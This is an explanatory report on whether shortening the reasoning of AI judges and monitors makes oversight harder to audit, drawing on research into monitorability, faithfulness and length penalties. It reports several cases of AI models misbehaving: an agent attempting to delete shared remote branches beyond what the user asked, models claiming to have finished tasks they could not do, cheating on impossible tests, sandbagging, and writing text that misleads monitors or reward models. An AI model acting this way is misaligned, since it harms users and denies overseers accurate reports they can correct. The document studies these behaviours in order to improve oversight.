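# Does shorter evaluator reasoning make AI oversight harder to audit?

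## What an evaluator's verdict leaves for an auditor to check

Large language models are programs, trained mostly on text, that answer questions and write software. A model that uses tools to carry out tasks on a computer by itself is called an agent. Nobody can read everything these systems produce, so developers have other models do much of the checking. An evaluator is an AI model that assesses another model's output or action. Its verdict is a score, a preference between two answers, or a ruling on whether an action may go ahead. Many evaluators write some reasoning before the verdict. Producing that text takes time and money, and developers have found many ways to shorten or omit it, which may leave less for an auditor to check later.

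### Judges and monitors

A judge is an evaluator that scores or ranks answers. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines it as a function that takes one or more samples, plus a context for assessing them, and returns a score, label, ranking, preference or written rationale. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) distinguishes among judges that only measure, judges whose scores train another model, and judges that give feedback inside a system of several agents. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds another use, selecting synthetic training data.

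A judge's biases spread furthest when its verdicts are used in training. If the judge consistently favours the wrong thing, the model being trained learns to produce it. A generative reward model is a judge that writes out an assessment before giving the preference or score used to train a model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one for tasks where no simple test can establish whether an answer is right. The network being trained also serves as the judge, and DeepSeek trains it in both roles together.

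A monitor is an evaluator that watches a model at work and flags or blocks harmful behaviour. Typically, one AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text behind them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) says that companies, outside organisations and governments already do this during training, evaluation and deployment.

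Some monitors replace a human decision. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used to ask the user before any action outside its sandbox, a closed-off working area. A separate model can now approve or deny the action instead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review. The monitor approved 713 of these and denied 7. The human check had not been strong either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a rival product, accept 93% of permission requests and that many stop paying close attention to what they approve.

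A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. Anthropic put its own monitor's false negative rate at 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Fixing the monitor depends on knowing why it missed these cases, which the error rate alone does not show.

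### One decision, four records

Programmers keep parallel versions of a project, called branches, either locally on their own machines or remotely on a shared server, where colleagues may depend on them. In a case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match names, and issued a command to delete the matches. Anthropic wants its monitor to block this command because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches.

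Anthropic published those grounds but not the monitor's text, so the wording of the records below is illustrative. All four represent the same verdict, that the agent may not delete the branches.

| Form of the record | What the auditor finds in the log |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning trace | "The instruction is 'clean up old branches'. The agent listed branches on the server and now wants to delete every name that matches a pattern. The user never mentioned the server, and deleting local copies would satisfy the request. Other people may be using these branches. Did the user approve this earlier? They approved deleting one local branch, which does not cover it. The deletion is hard to reverse. Block." |
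| Two-sentence rationale | "The user did not say that remote branches should go. Deleting them is hard to reverse." |
| Bare verdict | "No" |
| Vector | 0.12, −1.87, 0.44, 2.03, and so on for thousands of entries |

An auditor needs the evaluator's prompt to interpret even a bare "no". In the table, "no" means the agent may not proceed. In the one-word filter that Anthropic's monitor runs first, "no" means allow and "yes" means block. An auditor who had the log without the prompt could read every decision backwards.

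The vector, a snapshot of the numbers inside the model, may hold everything the verdict depended on, but a person cannot read it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that methods for interpreting a model's internals do not yet give as much insight as the model's written reasoning.

An evaluator's reasoning trace and its rationale are both ordinary prose, so they are easy to confuse. The trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model generates before its verdict. Each word the model generates becomes input for the next, so the trace can affect the verdict, although the Frontier Model Forum cautions that it may not perfectly reflect the model's internal computation. The rationale is the explanation given to the reader with the verdict, and it may differ from the trace. It may also have a use beyond documentation.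 When OpenAI's monitor denies an action, its rationale goes back to the coding agent to help it find a safer route. Trębacz and colleagues run this monitor at a low reasoning setting, so a useful rationale does not require a long trace.

Most research in this area concerns monitorability, meaning how accurately a monitor can predict a given property of a model's behaviour from the model's outputs. The trace in those studies usually belongs to the model being monitored, while the main concern here is the evaluator's own trace. The two coding monitors keep the agent's trace separate from the evaluator's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer does not see the agent's hidden reasoning. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision. Evaluators are language models too, so findings about traces in general are relevant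 to them. But those findings may not apply to evaluators, because judging an action is a different task from solving a maths problem.

### What a record can have and what it can lack

Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdict. Nobody can observe this directly. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measure it through behaviour instead. They ask a second model to predict how the first will answer a related question, once without the first model's trace and once with it. If the shares of correct predictions are *a*(without) and *a*(with), the score is

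(*a*(with) − *a*(without)) / (1 − *a*(without)).

This is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the trace provides. If a predictor goes from 60% to 75% correct with the trace, it gains 15 of a possible 40 percentage points, or 37.5%.

The same idea applies to the branch deletion. According to the rationale, the monitor blocked the command because the user hadn't mentioned remote branches. Suppose the user had written "delete the old branches on the server too". Someone who believed the rationale would expect the monitor to allow the command. If the monitor still blocks it, and turns out to block anything containing the word "delete", then the rationale was unfaithful, even though it was clear and sensible.

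Legibility and coverage concern the text itself. Legibility is whether a person can follow it, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a model grade each from 0 to 4. In one example, the question is in English and is about the long side of a right triangle whose short sides are 3 and 4. A complete derivation in German gets 4 for coverage but 0 for legibility, because the person checking is assumed to be the person who asked. The line "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it skips the steps that lead to 25.

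By this standard, the two-sentence rationale is perfectly legible but incomplete, because it leaves out the search for earlier approval. The full trace, translated into German, would be complete but not legible to an English-speaking user. Grades for legibility and completeness don't measure faithfulness, because a readable and complete argument may have had no influence on the verdict.

Applying these grades to evaluators requires care, because Emmons and colleagues use them only for correct answers, and only on tasks hard enough that the model has to write out its reasoning. An auditor is mostly looking for incorrect verdicts. A capable model might also settle the branch case without needing to write out its reasoning, so the trace could be a justification written after the decision was made.

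A stated reason is checkable if an auditor can test it against the material that was judged. An auditor can check "The user did not say that remote branches should go" by searching the session, but can't test "This seems risky" that way. The full trace is less checkable than its length suggests, because the session may not show whether other people are using the branches.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) automates part of this work by having a model compare each judge's explanation with its verdict. The model fails explanations that contradict the verdict, do not justify it or are too vague to support it. This check would catch a vague explanation such as "this seems risky", but it might miss an invented reason such as "the user forbade all deletions", because that reason does support the verdict. The auditor needs the evidence to detect an invented reason.

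*RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests how well models find bugs in hardware design code, shows how much an auditor can learn from the explanation behind a verdict. Two models, given the specification and the output of a failing simulation, sorted the reviewers' explanations by whether they named the real defect, asserted a false one or were vague. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation labelled false. Across 1,309 correct detections, 94% of the explanations cited the real defect, so correct verdicts were usually well founded. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception. It labelled 74% of the buggy modules as buggy but correctly explained only 41%, so about 45% of its correct verdicts lacked a correct explanation. An auditor who saw only the verdicts could not tell these from the rest.

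Auditability is whether a reviewer with limited time can use the records kept to find verdicts that are wrong or were wrongly reached. (*Loss of Oversight*, by AISI's Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), uses "audit" differently, to mean examining a model before its release.) Auditability depends on the reviewer and the volume of records as much as on any single text. At ten seconds each, a person could read short rationales for all 713 approvals in OpenAI's illustration in about two hours. Reading full traces at two minutes each would take almost 24 hours. A shorter record can therefore be easier to audit, provided that it keeps the reasons that matter. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) lists verdicts without a logged rationale among the failures of AI-judged evaluation. It recommends logging a rationale for each verdict and auditing a human-checked sample, but does not test whether this helps.

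### How developers shorten reasoning

Length pressure is anything that makes reasoning shorter. Developers apply it in several ways, and often combine them:

- A prompt can ask for concise reasoning or state a budget in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. It can also contain a dummy reasoning passage, already filled in, so that the model goes straight to its answer, a method that *DLER* (2025) describes.
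- An effort setting selects how much the model reasons. DeepSeek-V4 has three such modes, and DeepSeek trained each with its own length penalty and its own limit on how much text the model can handle.
- A token cap limits the trace while the model is running and leaves the model itself unchanged. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) contrasts such run-time control with methods that tighten the limit step by step during training.
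- A length penalty makes long traces less rewarding during training, so that the model comes to write shorter ones unprompted.
- Pruning removes apparently redundant tokens or steps from existing traces, and distillation trains a model on shorter traces like these. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) describes a further shortcut, which merges the parameters of a reasoning model with those of an ordinary one.
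- Selective reasoning saves written reasoning for some cases. Anthropic's monitor writes a trace only for actions that its one-word filter has flagged, while a method described in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) switches reasoning on and off by difficulty.
- Reasoning in continuous states replaces written steps with vectors that the model passes from one stage of its computation to the next. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may already have moved in this direction: draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, cites a report that it is a looped transformer, a design that runs its internal state through the same layers repeatedly.

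The formula for a length penalty determines which traces come under pressure to change length. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compare three training methods, including ThinkPrune and L1. ThinkPrune cuts every response off at a fixed limit and rewards it if what remains contains the correct answer, so there is no pressure to shorten a response already under the limit. L1 puts a target length in the prompt. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, minus a constant times the distance from the target, so a trace can lose reward by being too short or too long.

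Their third method, a group length penalty, compares several responses to the same problem. It adds a constant times

0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest).

For three correct responses of 100, 300 and 500 tokens, this term is 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The pressure to be shorter continues as long as lengths differ, because some response is always the longest. Incorrect responses earn nothing for being short. None of the three rewards depends on what the trace contains. A monitor trained this way would lose no reward if it reached the correct verdict on the branch deletion without checking for earlier approval.

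### Worse verdicts, or verdicts that are harder to audit?

Shortening an evaluator's reasoning could make its verdicts less accurate, and it could also make wrong verdicts harder to find. Each effect needs its own experiment. Researchers can measure accuracy by comparing verdicts with known correct answers at different reasoning lengths, without reading the reasoning. To measure auditability, they have to give reviewers the evaluator's records, including records of wrong verdicts, and measure how many of the errors the reviewers find and how long it takes.

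Bare verdicts can be as accurate as full traces and still be harder to audit. A monitor might let through 17 of 100 dangerous deletions whether it gives a full trace or only a verdict. With the traces, a reviewer might read "the user approved a similar deletion earlier" and recognise that the monitor misread consent. With only verdicts, the reviewer has to open each session and judge it afresh, which is possible but takes more work. Judging afresh also won't expose a correct verdict reached for a bad reason. For example, a monitor that blocks the branch deletion because of the word "delete" looks fine until someone runs it again on a different request.

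More reasoning might also improve an evaluator's verdicts without making them easier to audit. If the decisive step is on the fourth page of a trace, a reviewer with 700 other records to read will probably never see it.

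## Theory: what length pressure removes first

Shorter reasoning could make an evaluator less accurate, harder to audit or both, depending on which passages disappear first. *Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) distinguishes two reasons why models write out their reasoning. On some tasks a model has to, because it cannot reach the answer otherwise. On others it only tends to, and a length penalty might override that tendency and cause it to skip important steps. Much of what an auditor wants to read may be reasoning that the model does not need to write out to reach its answer.

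### A price on every token

Suppose that a developer trains a judge with the reward

share of correct verdicts − (cost per token × number of tokens).

Training with a length penalty favors keeping a passage only if it improves accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty for its length. Text that is useful only to an auditor does not improve accuracy, so keeping it always lowers the reward. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) predicts that, in principle, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with a length penalty should suppress any written information that the model does not need for its final answer.

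Imagine a judge that decides which of two summaries of a contract is more accurate. Summary A carries the label "written by a lawyer". Without written reasoning, the judge is right 70% of the time. Its full trace contains three passages:

- A deciding finding (40 tokens): summary B gives the notice period as 60 days, but clause 9 of the contract gives 30. Findings like this raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.90.
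- A confirming finding (40 tokens): summary B also names the wrong court. This adds 0.01.
- An admission (25 tokens): the label inclined the judge towards A before it had compared either summary with the contract. This adds nothing, because the label has its effect whether or not the judge mentions it.

At a cost of 0.001 per token, the rewards are as follows.

| What the judge writes | Tokens | Accuracy | Reward |
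|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| Deciding finding | 40 | 0.90 | 0.860 |
| Deciding finding and admission | 65 | 0.90 | 0.835 |
| Both findings | 80 | 0.91 | 0.830 |
| Full trace | 105 | 0.91 | 0.805 |

Training therefore favours traces that state only the finding that decides the verdict. Accuracy falls by one point, the trace becomes 62% shorter, and the admission disappears. A developer who tracked only accuracy and cost would probably consider this a good result.

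The deciding finding is worth keeping at a length penalty of up to 0.005 per token, and the confirming finding at up to 0.00025. The admission isn't worth keeping at any penalty above zero, so even very light pressure removes it first, and removing it doesn't change accuracy.

The example leaves out some reasons the admission might survive training. If writing it led the judge to go back and discount the label, accuracy might rise, and a gain of more than 2.5 points would outweigh the length penalty. Dropping the admission also shortens the reasoning so little that training might never find the improvement. Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that explaining a complex diagnosis may take thousands of tokens, while admitting that a suggestion influenced an answer may take one sentence.

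The form of the penalty matters too. Under a fixed limit of 200 tokens, as in ThinkPrune, the judge loses no reward by keeping all 105 tokens. Under a group length penalty, when every response in a group is correct, their rewards differ only because of length. If each response independently has a 90% chance of being correct, all the responses in a group of eight will be correct 43% of the time.

### Why judging is more exposed than mathematics

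A correct answer to a hard maths problem is good evidence that the model reasoned validly. Guan and colleagues use this to test traces for missing reasoning. They chose maths and physics problems with hard-to-guess answers, and experts listed the theorems that each known solution requires. One problem, about the speed of a short-lived particle, has three known solutions. A model that answers it correctly has almost certainly used one of them, so a trace that contains none of them is incomplete.

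A correct verdict is much weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a correct numerical answer, because there are few verdicts to choose from. Suppose a judge finds the real error in 60% of cases and guesses in the rest. With two possible verdicts, it is right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. If the answer were a whole number from 0 to 999, fewer than one in a thousand correct answers would be lucky guesses. Bias can also produce correct verdicts. A judge that always prefers the lawyer's summary is right whenever that summary is better, and in those cases it earns the same reward as a judge that read the contract.

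A two-valued verdict carries at most one bit of information, while a number from 0 to 999 can carry about ten. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) prove that a trace must be informative about the output to help a monitor predict a property of that output, but that this is not sufficient. The sentence "A is better" carries the whole bit, since it predicts the verdict perfectly, but it gives no reason for the verdict.

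Bias is also harder to establish from the verdicts alone when there are few possible verdicts. Guan and colleagues compare how often a model gives an answer with a hint (*p*₁) and without it (*p*₀). At least (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ of the hinted answers must be due to the hint. In their example, a model follows a hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options, so it picks the hinted option 85% of the time, against 25% without the hint. The formula gives a lower bound of 71% for the share of those answers due to the hint, while the true share is 94%.

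For a judge with two options, the same behaviour gives 90% and 50%, so the provable share drops to 44%, although the true share is 89%. Neither comparison identifies which verdicts the hint changed. An admission would, so it is more useful to someone auditing a judge.

### Why shortening might do little harm

Much of the reasoning that models write is repetition. In *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained two small models first to be brief and then to explore different solutions. Reasoning shrank to roughly a fifth of its original length on six maths benchmarks. On one of these, MATH, the smaller model's reasoning fell from 5,485 tokens to 1,180, while its accuracy went from 87.2% to 87.4%. The larger model, however, lost about three percentage points of accuracy on two of the harder benchmarks.

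Developers may be able to shorten reasoning more than they usually do. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports that asking models to be concise shortens their reasoning by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 at similar accuracy. It estimates that the best possible compression would shorten the reasoning by a factor of 3.2 to 11.2, assuming each question needs a minimum number of tokens. An auditor loses nothing if a trace states the deciding finding once instead of five times.

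Length pressure affects connecting words as well as repeats. Zhu and colleagues found that it penalises words such as "therefore" and "thus", which training for accuracy encourages. Without them, an auditor may have to guess which finding supports which conclusion.

Some cases are hard enough that the model cannot drop intermediate steps without getting the answer wrong. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. As Korbak and colleagues explain, information can return from a later layer to an earlier one only if the model writes a token and reads it back. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text.

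*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only a narrow class of problems without written steps. With *T* written steps, it can solve any problem that a logic circuit of size *T* can solve.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for one idealised kind of transformer, some problems need a number of tokens proportional to the size of the input. Two examples are deciding whether most entries in a list are ones and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Judges face similar problems when they check whether a submission meets most items on a long checklist, or whether untrusted input can reach a dangerous command through a series of function calls. As such inputs grow, any fixed token budget eventually becomes too small. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought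 Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves similar bounds for another idealised kind of transformer. These results describe how the number of tokens needed grows with the input, so they can't be used to calculate the length at which a particular judge would start to fail.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure how much a model can do without writing anything. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can perform without an interpretable intermediate step, and they calculated upper limits on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) developed a version that anyone can calculate before training from a model's design, training recipe and deployment settings. They found that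 opaque serial depth has grown slowly across open-weight models and that ordinary later training, including reinforcement learning, does not change it.

Length penalties can make a judge write less, but they cannot add layers to the model. If a case needs more dependent steps than the layers allow, the judge either writes them down or gets the case wrong, which the developer sees as a fall in accuracy. But the developer has no comparable signal when an admission disappears from the reasoning.

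Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show how far this reassurance extends. Reasoning may be necessary for the answer but not for the influence that an auditor wants to know about. They distinguish four levels, which a medical diagnosis can illustrate:

- **Level 0:** The model can reach the diagnosis without written reasoning.
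- **Level 1:** It needs written reasoning for the diagnosis, perhaps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but the patient's age can affect the answer separately, in a single step at the end.
- **Level 2:** Age acts through the written reasoning, for example by slightly biasing many of its steps.
- **Level 3:** Taking age into account requires a run of consecutive steps devoted mainly to age.

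Bürger and colleagues expect written reasoning to reveal an influence reliably only at level 3, and only if the run is long enough. They tested the lower levels partly by having Qwen3-8B, a small open model, diagnose thyroid disease. They removed one fact at a time from the patient's record and compared the answers. To ensure the reasoning was necessary, they counted only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without it. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, but the traces almost never gave either as a reason.

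They then took traces written without the fact and added the fact to the record only once the model had settled on an answer. This produced 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence had therefore acted through the written reasoning, yet the model hadn't disclosed it. The experiment added no length pressure, so an auditor can't assume that the original, longer traces contained the admissions.

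A lawyer's label can probably influence a judge without a long chain of steps. The argument from necessary steps therefore gives us reason to expect that a judge under length pressure will still write out the comparison with the contract, if that comparison is hard enough, but not that it will still admit the label's influence.

Finally, people are more likely to read a short text. An auditor could read 2.6 traces of 40 tokens in the time it takes to read one full trace of 105. If reading takes up most of the auditor's time, short traces are better as long as each exposes more than 38% of the errors that a full trace would. Checking the contract takes the same time either way, which reduces the advantage. A short trace exposes a misreading of clause 9 as well as a full one does, but short traces don't show when the label swayed the judge, however many the auditor reads.

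### Charging for information instead of length

A flat charge treats every token as equally useful. Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, propose charging for information instead. They start from the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping what predicts a chosen target. If *X* is the case, *Z* the trace and *Y* the correct answer, the aim is to maximise

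*I*(*Z*; *Y* | *X*) − β *I*(*X*; *Z*).

The first term measures how much the trace adds to what the case already reveals about the answer. It takes the case as given because the model can reread the case when answering, so repeating it in the trace is unnecessary. The second term measures how much information the trace carries over from the case, and β sets the penalty on that information.

Neither quantity is practical to calculate directly. Massoli and colleagues instead give 1 for a correct answer and subtract β times the sum of −log *Q*(token), where *Q* is the probability that a separate language model, without access to the case, assigns to each token given the earlier ones. Before multiplying by β, the penalty is 0.69 for a token with a probability of one half and 6.9 for a token with a probability of one in a thousand. If *Q* were the same for every token, the penalty would depend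 only on the number of tokens, so an ordinary length penalty is a special case of this scheme.

Across five benchmarks, four in maths and one in science, accuracy was 1.6 to 3.9 points higher with the scheme than with a flat length penalty at similar average lengths. In one model, the scheme also left fewer phrases such as "wait" and "let me double-check" in the traces, 7.5 per thousand tokens against 12.2 under the flat penalty. One problem gives 912,673 as the cube of a two-digit number and asks for the sum of that number's digits. The original model used 965 tokens to try 98, then try 97 and check it again. The compressed version went straight to 97 and used 210 tokens.

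An auditor would probably be satisfied with that shorter solution, since anyone can check it by multiplying out 97³. The discarded checks might be more useful in a judge's trace, where a "wait" can mark a point at which the judge nearly reached a different verdict. A reviewer with little time could start there.

The penalty on unusual words is a bigger concern. Because *Q* has not seen the contract, details such as "clause 9" and "60 days" are penalised more than "summary B is less accurate". An auditor needs those details to check the judge's reason. If the judge must write them down to reach the correct verdict, the gain in accuracy can outweigh the penalty. If it can spot the discrepancy without writing it down, training favours the vague sentence. Massoli and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may fall on tokens that the reasoning depends on. They answer that accuracy held up at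 matched lengths, which is evidence that the model kept what it needed to reach a verdict, but an auditor may need more.

The admission is no better protected than under a flat penalty. At the milder of the two main settings (β = 0.00005), 25 tokens with an average penalty of 2 each before scaling by β would reduce the reward by 0.0025. That is a tenth of the penalty in the contract example, but the admission still adds nothing to accuracy. Training would preserve it if the target *Y* included whether the label had influenced the verdict.

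Anwar and colleagues try something close to this by rewarding informative traces directly. One reward favors traces that make the model's output more predictable than its other traces for the same prompt do. It would not help with a judge that always picks the lawyer's summary, because the verdict is equally predictable from every trace. Their alternative rewards a trace when a monitor reading it reaches the right conclusion. In the contract example, a bonus of more than 0.025 would preserve the admission, but the developer would first have to know which verdicts the label had swayed.

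### Predictions that experiments can test

Both sides can agree that length pressure removes repetition and that enough of it reduces accuracy. They disagree about the effects of moderate pressure. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues' summary, Kaufmann and colleagues predict that length penalties reduce monitorability. Experiments should give different results depending on whether shortening removes the text auditors use early on or removes mostly repetition.

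| Measurement | If text useful only to auditors goes early | If repetition absorbs most of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions under light compression | They become rarer while accuracy holds | They remain until accuracy falls |
| Judging compared with hard maths, at equal compression | Judges lose more admissions | The losses are similar |
| A charge on every token compared with a loose cap | The charge removes more admissions | Both leave most admissions in place |
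| Biased verdicts that reviewers find per hour | Fewer, even though they read more records | As many or more |

Researchers have to measure the bias again after compression, because compression may also reduce the bias, leaving less of it to disclose. Suppose a judge picks A 90% of the time with the label and 50% without it. At least 44% of its verdicts for A with the label are then due to the label. If only 22% of the traces for these A verdicts mention the label's influence, the judge discloses it in at most half of the cases where it should.

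Researchers could also give a judge a fixed token budget, attach a misleading label to the work, and gradually lengthen the checklist. If the argument from necessary steps is right, accuracy will eventually fall as the checklist grows. If the argument that brevity harms auditing is right, admissions will already be missing on the short checklists, where accuracy is still intact.

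## Experiments on reasoning models: length, monitorability and safety

Most experiments on reasoning length test models that solve problems or carry out tasks, rather than models that judge. The broadest measurements come from Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, who had one model, usually GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort, read other models' output and work out what those models had done and why. Their suite of 13 evaluations covers 24 task environments, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

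### Finding out what a trace should reveal

To grade a monitor, researchers have to know the truth about the behaviour in question. That is easy when a model has deleted a file and hard when a hint may have swayed its answer. Guan and colleagues use three kinds of evaluation:

- In an intervention evaluation, they change one part of the input and compare the model's answers with and without the change. One version asks for a diagnosis and adds the patient's own opinion to the case file. Another, Scruples, asks whether the writer of a real-life anecdote behaved badly, and presents the user as that writer. If the answers shift, the change caused the shift, so the trace ought to show its influence.
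- A process evaluation is the kind of test described earlier with the short-lived particle: the trace behind a correct answer should contain one of the problem's few known solutions.
- In an outcome-property evaluation, the result itself gives the behaviour away. For example, a model has to write a program that meets an impossible speed limit. If the program passes the tests, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should notice.

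In the intervention evaluations, the monitor's instructions always state that the model received the added material, even when it did not. The monitor therefore has to find signs of influence in the model's output and can't infer the answer from its own prompt.

### Scoring the monitor

The score, which Guan and colleagues call g-mean², is

true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80 of 100 cheating programs and clears 95 of 100 legitimate ones scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Flipping a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and flagging everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

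A more common measure, F1, combines the true positive rate with the share of flags that are correct, so it depends on how often models misbehave. If a monitor correctly classifies 99% of cheating programs and 99% of honest ones, its F1 is 0.99 when half of the programs cheat and 0.66 when one in a hundred does, but its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases. Models cheat at different rates, so differences in their F1 scores would reflect how often they cheat as well as how visible the cheating is.

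Process evaluations have no clear negative cases, because a model can follow a valid method and still slip on the arithmetic. There the score is simply the true positive rate. Intervention evaluations need a different adjustment, since nobody can say which individual answers the change caused. The formula becomes

min(1, share flagged / share provably due to the change) × √(TNR with the change × TNR without it),

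where TNR is the true negative rate. Consider again the judge for which at least 44% of the verdicts for summary A are due to the lawyer's label. If a monitor flags 33% of its verdicts for A, the first factor is 0.74. With true negative rates of 0.90 and 0.98, the second factor is 0.94, and the score is 0.70.

This formula inflates scores for judges. The true share in that example was 89%, so a monitor that caught only half of the influenced verdicts would still get the maximum score on the first factor. Guan and colleagues recommend open-ended questions because a model rarely gives the suggested answer to them by chance, so the provable share is close to the true one. A high score for the traces of a judge with two options would be weaker evidence of monitorability than the same score for a model answering open-ended questions.

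### Longer traces score higher

Guan and colleagues ran the same models at several reasoning efforts, and monitorability generally rose as the traces became longer. A monitor that read only the trace did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answer, and a monitor that saw everything usually did best. Monitors scored so low with actions alone, or with short traces, that the researchers doubt such monitoring could keep future systems safe unless monitors become far more capable.

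Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception. It was relatively easy to monitor from its actions, and its reasoning traces were the least informative of the models tested. Another exception came from some of OpenAI's own training runs, where text in a model's final response misled the monitor, so showing a monitor more material occasionally makes its verdict worse. The researchers think the model probably wrote that text to get a higher score from a reward model.

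In a group of tasks called Flaky-tools, the model lacks an image it needs or finds that all its tools fail, and it misbehaves by claiming to have done the job anyway. Guan and colleagues found that some traces from these tasks gave a monitor no sign of the lie. Making such a claim takes no planning, so the model had little to reason about.

Average monitorability also largely rose and fell with the number of tokens the models spent thinking during two large reinforcement learning runs, one for OpenAI o3 and one for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both runs, it rose early and then stayed fairly level, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of the Codex Max run. On two sets of science and maths questions with hints, o3 became less monitorable as training went on, probably because it was thinking less about those questions.

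In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a third decline in the o3 results to noise rather than hidden reasoning. The decline appeared in a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Late in training the model had almost stopped sandbagging, and most of the remaining apparent cases were ordinary mistakes, with no sandbagging for the monitor to detect. Guan, Wang and colleagues now sample each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, use 60% of the samples to decide whether there is a real effect, and compute the score from the rest. From about step 600 onwards, fewer than a tenth of the questions qualify, and the team no longer reports a score.

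Dividing monitorability by the number of tokens gives a measure of efficiency that may appeal to an auditor with little time, but it can mislead. A 500-token trace that scores 0.4 is four times as efficient as a 4,000-token trace that scores 0.8, but it reveals far less. Guan and colleagues saw this when they rewarded a model for traces that made its later actions hard to predict. The traces became much shorter and monitorability fell, yet monitorability per token rose at first. Later, the length stabilized, monitorability kept falling, and some traces consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel".

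### What more visible reasoning costs

A developer can get longer traces by choosing a smaller model. OpenAI pretrained a family of models with amounts of computation spanning two orders of magnitude, gave them all the same reinforcement learning, and ran each at a range of reasoning efforts. A small model reasoning at length often came close to a large model reasoning briefly on maths, science and programming tests, and was much easier to monitor. In its summary, OpenAI suggests this is because a larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its thinking can happen without appearing in the text.

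This swap requires more computation and usually lowers capability slightly, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model size only once, one of the models was well off the trend, and the capability tests resembled the training tasks. OpenAI also left waiting time out of the comparison, which could matter a great deal for a monitor that makes an agent wait for its decision.

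In the same research, OpenAI also varied how much the monitor reasoned. More capable monitors were generally better at monitoring GPT-5 Thinking, and monitors that reason did better at higher reasoning effort. With o4-mini as the monitored model, extra effort helped more when the monitor could read o4-mini's trace than when it saw only actions and answers. Cutting a monitor's reasoning will therefore probably make its verdicts less accurate, especially when it has a long trace to interpret. OpenAI did not measure whether the monitor's own trace, short or long, would help a reviewer find the monitor's mistakes.

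Asking questions afterwards takes less compute. OpenAI kept the original question, trace and answer in the model's context and asked a follow-up such as "Did you do something sketchy?". The monitor then read the model's new reasoning. This raised monitorability, particularly for models that had first run at low effort, and repeating the question raised it further. Showing the monitor only the model's reply, without the new reasoning, helped less. A developer could question an evaluator in the same way, generating the extra text only when someone disputes a verdict. But the questions named the property under investigation, such as use of a hint, and an auditor may not know what to ask about.

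### Does length itself make the difference?

Comparisons between tasks can't show whether shorter reasoning is harder to audit. Hard problems produce long traces, and they also force a model to write down steps that it could skip on easy ones, so a monitor would find more in the long traces even if the extra length had no effect.

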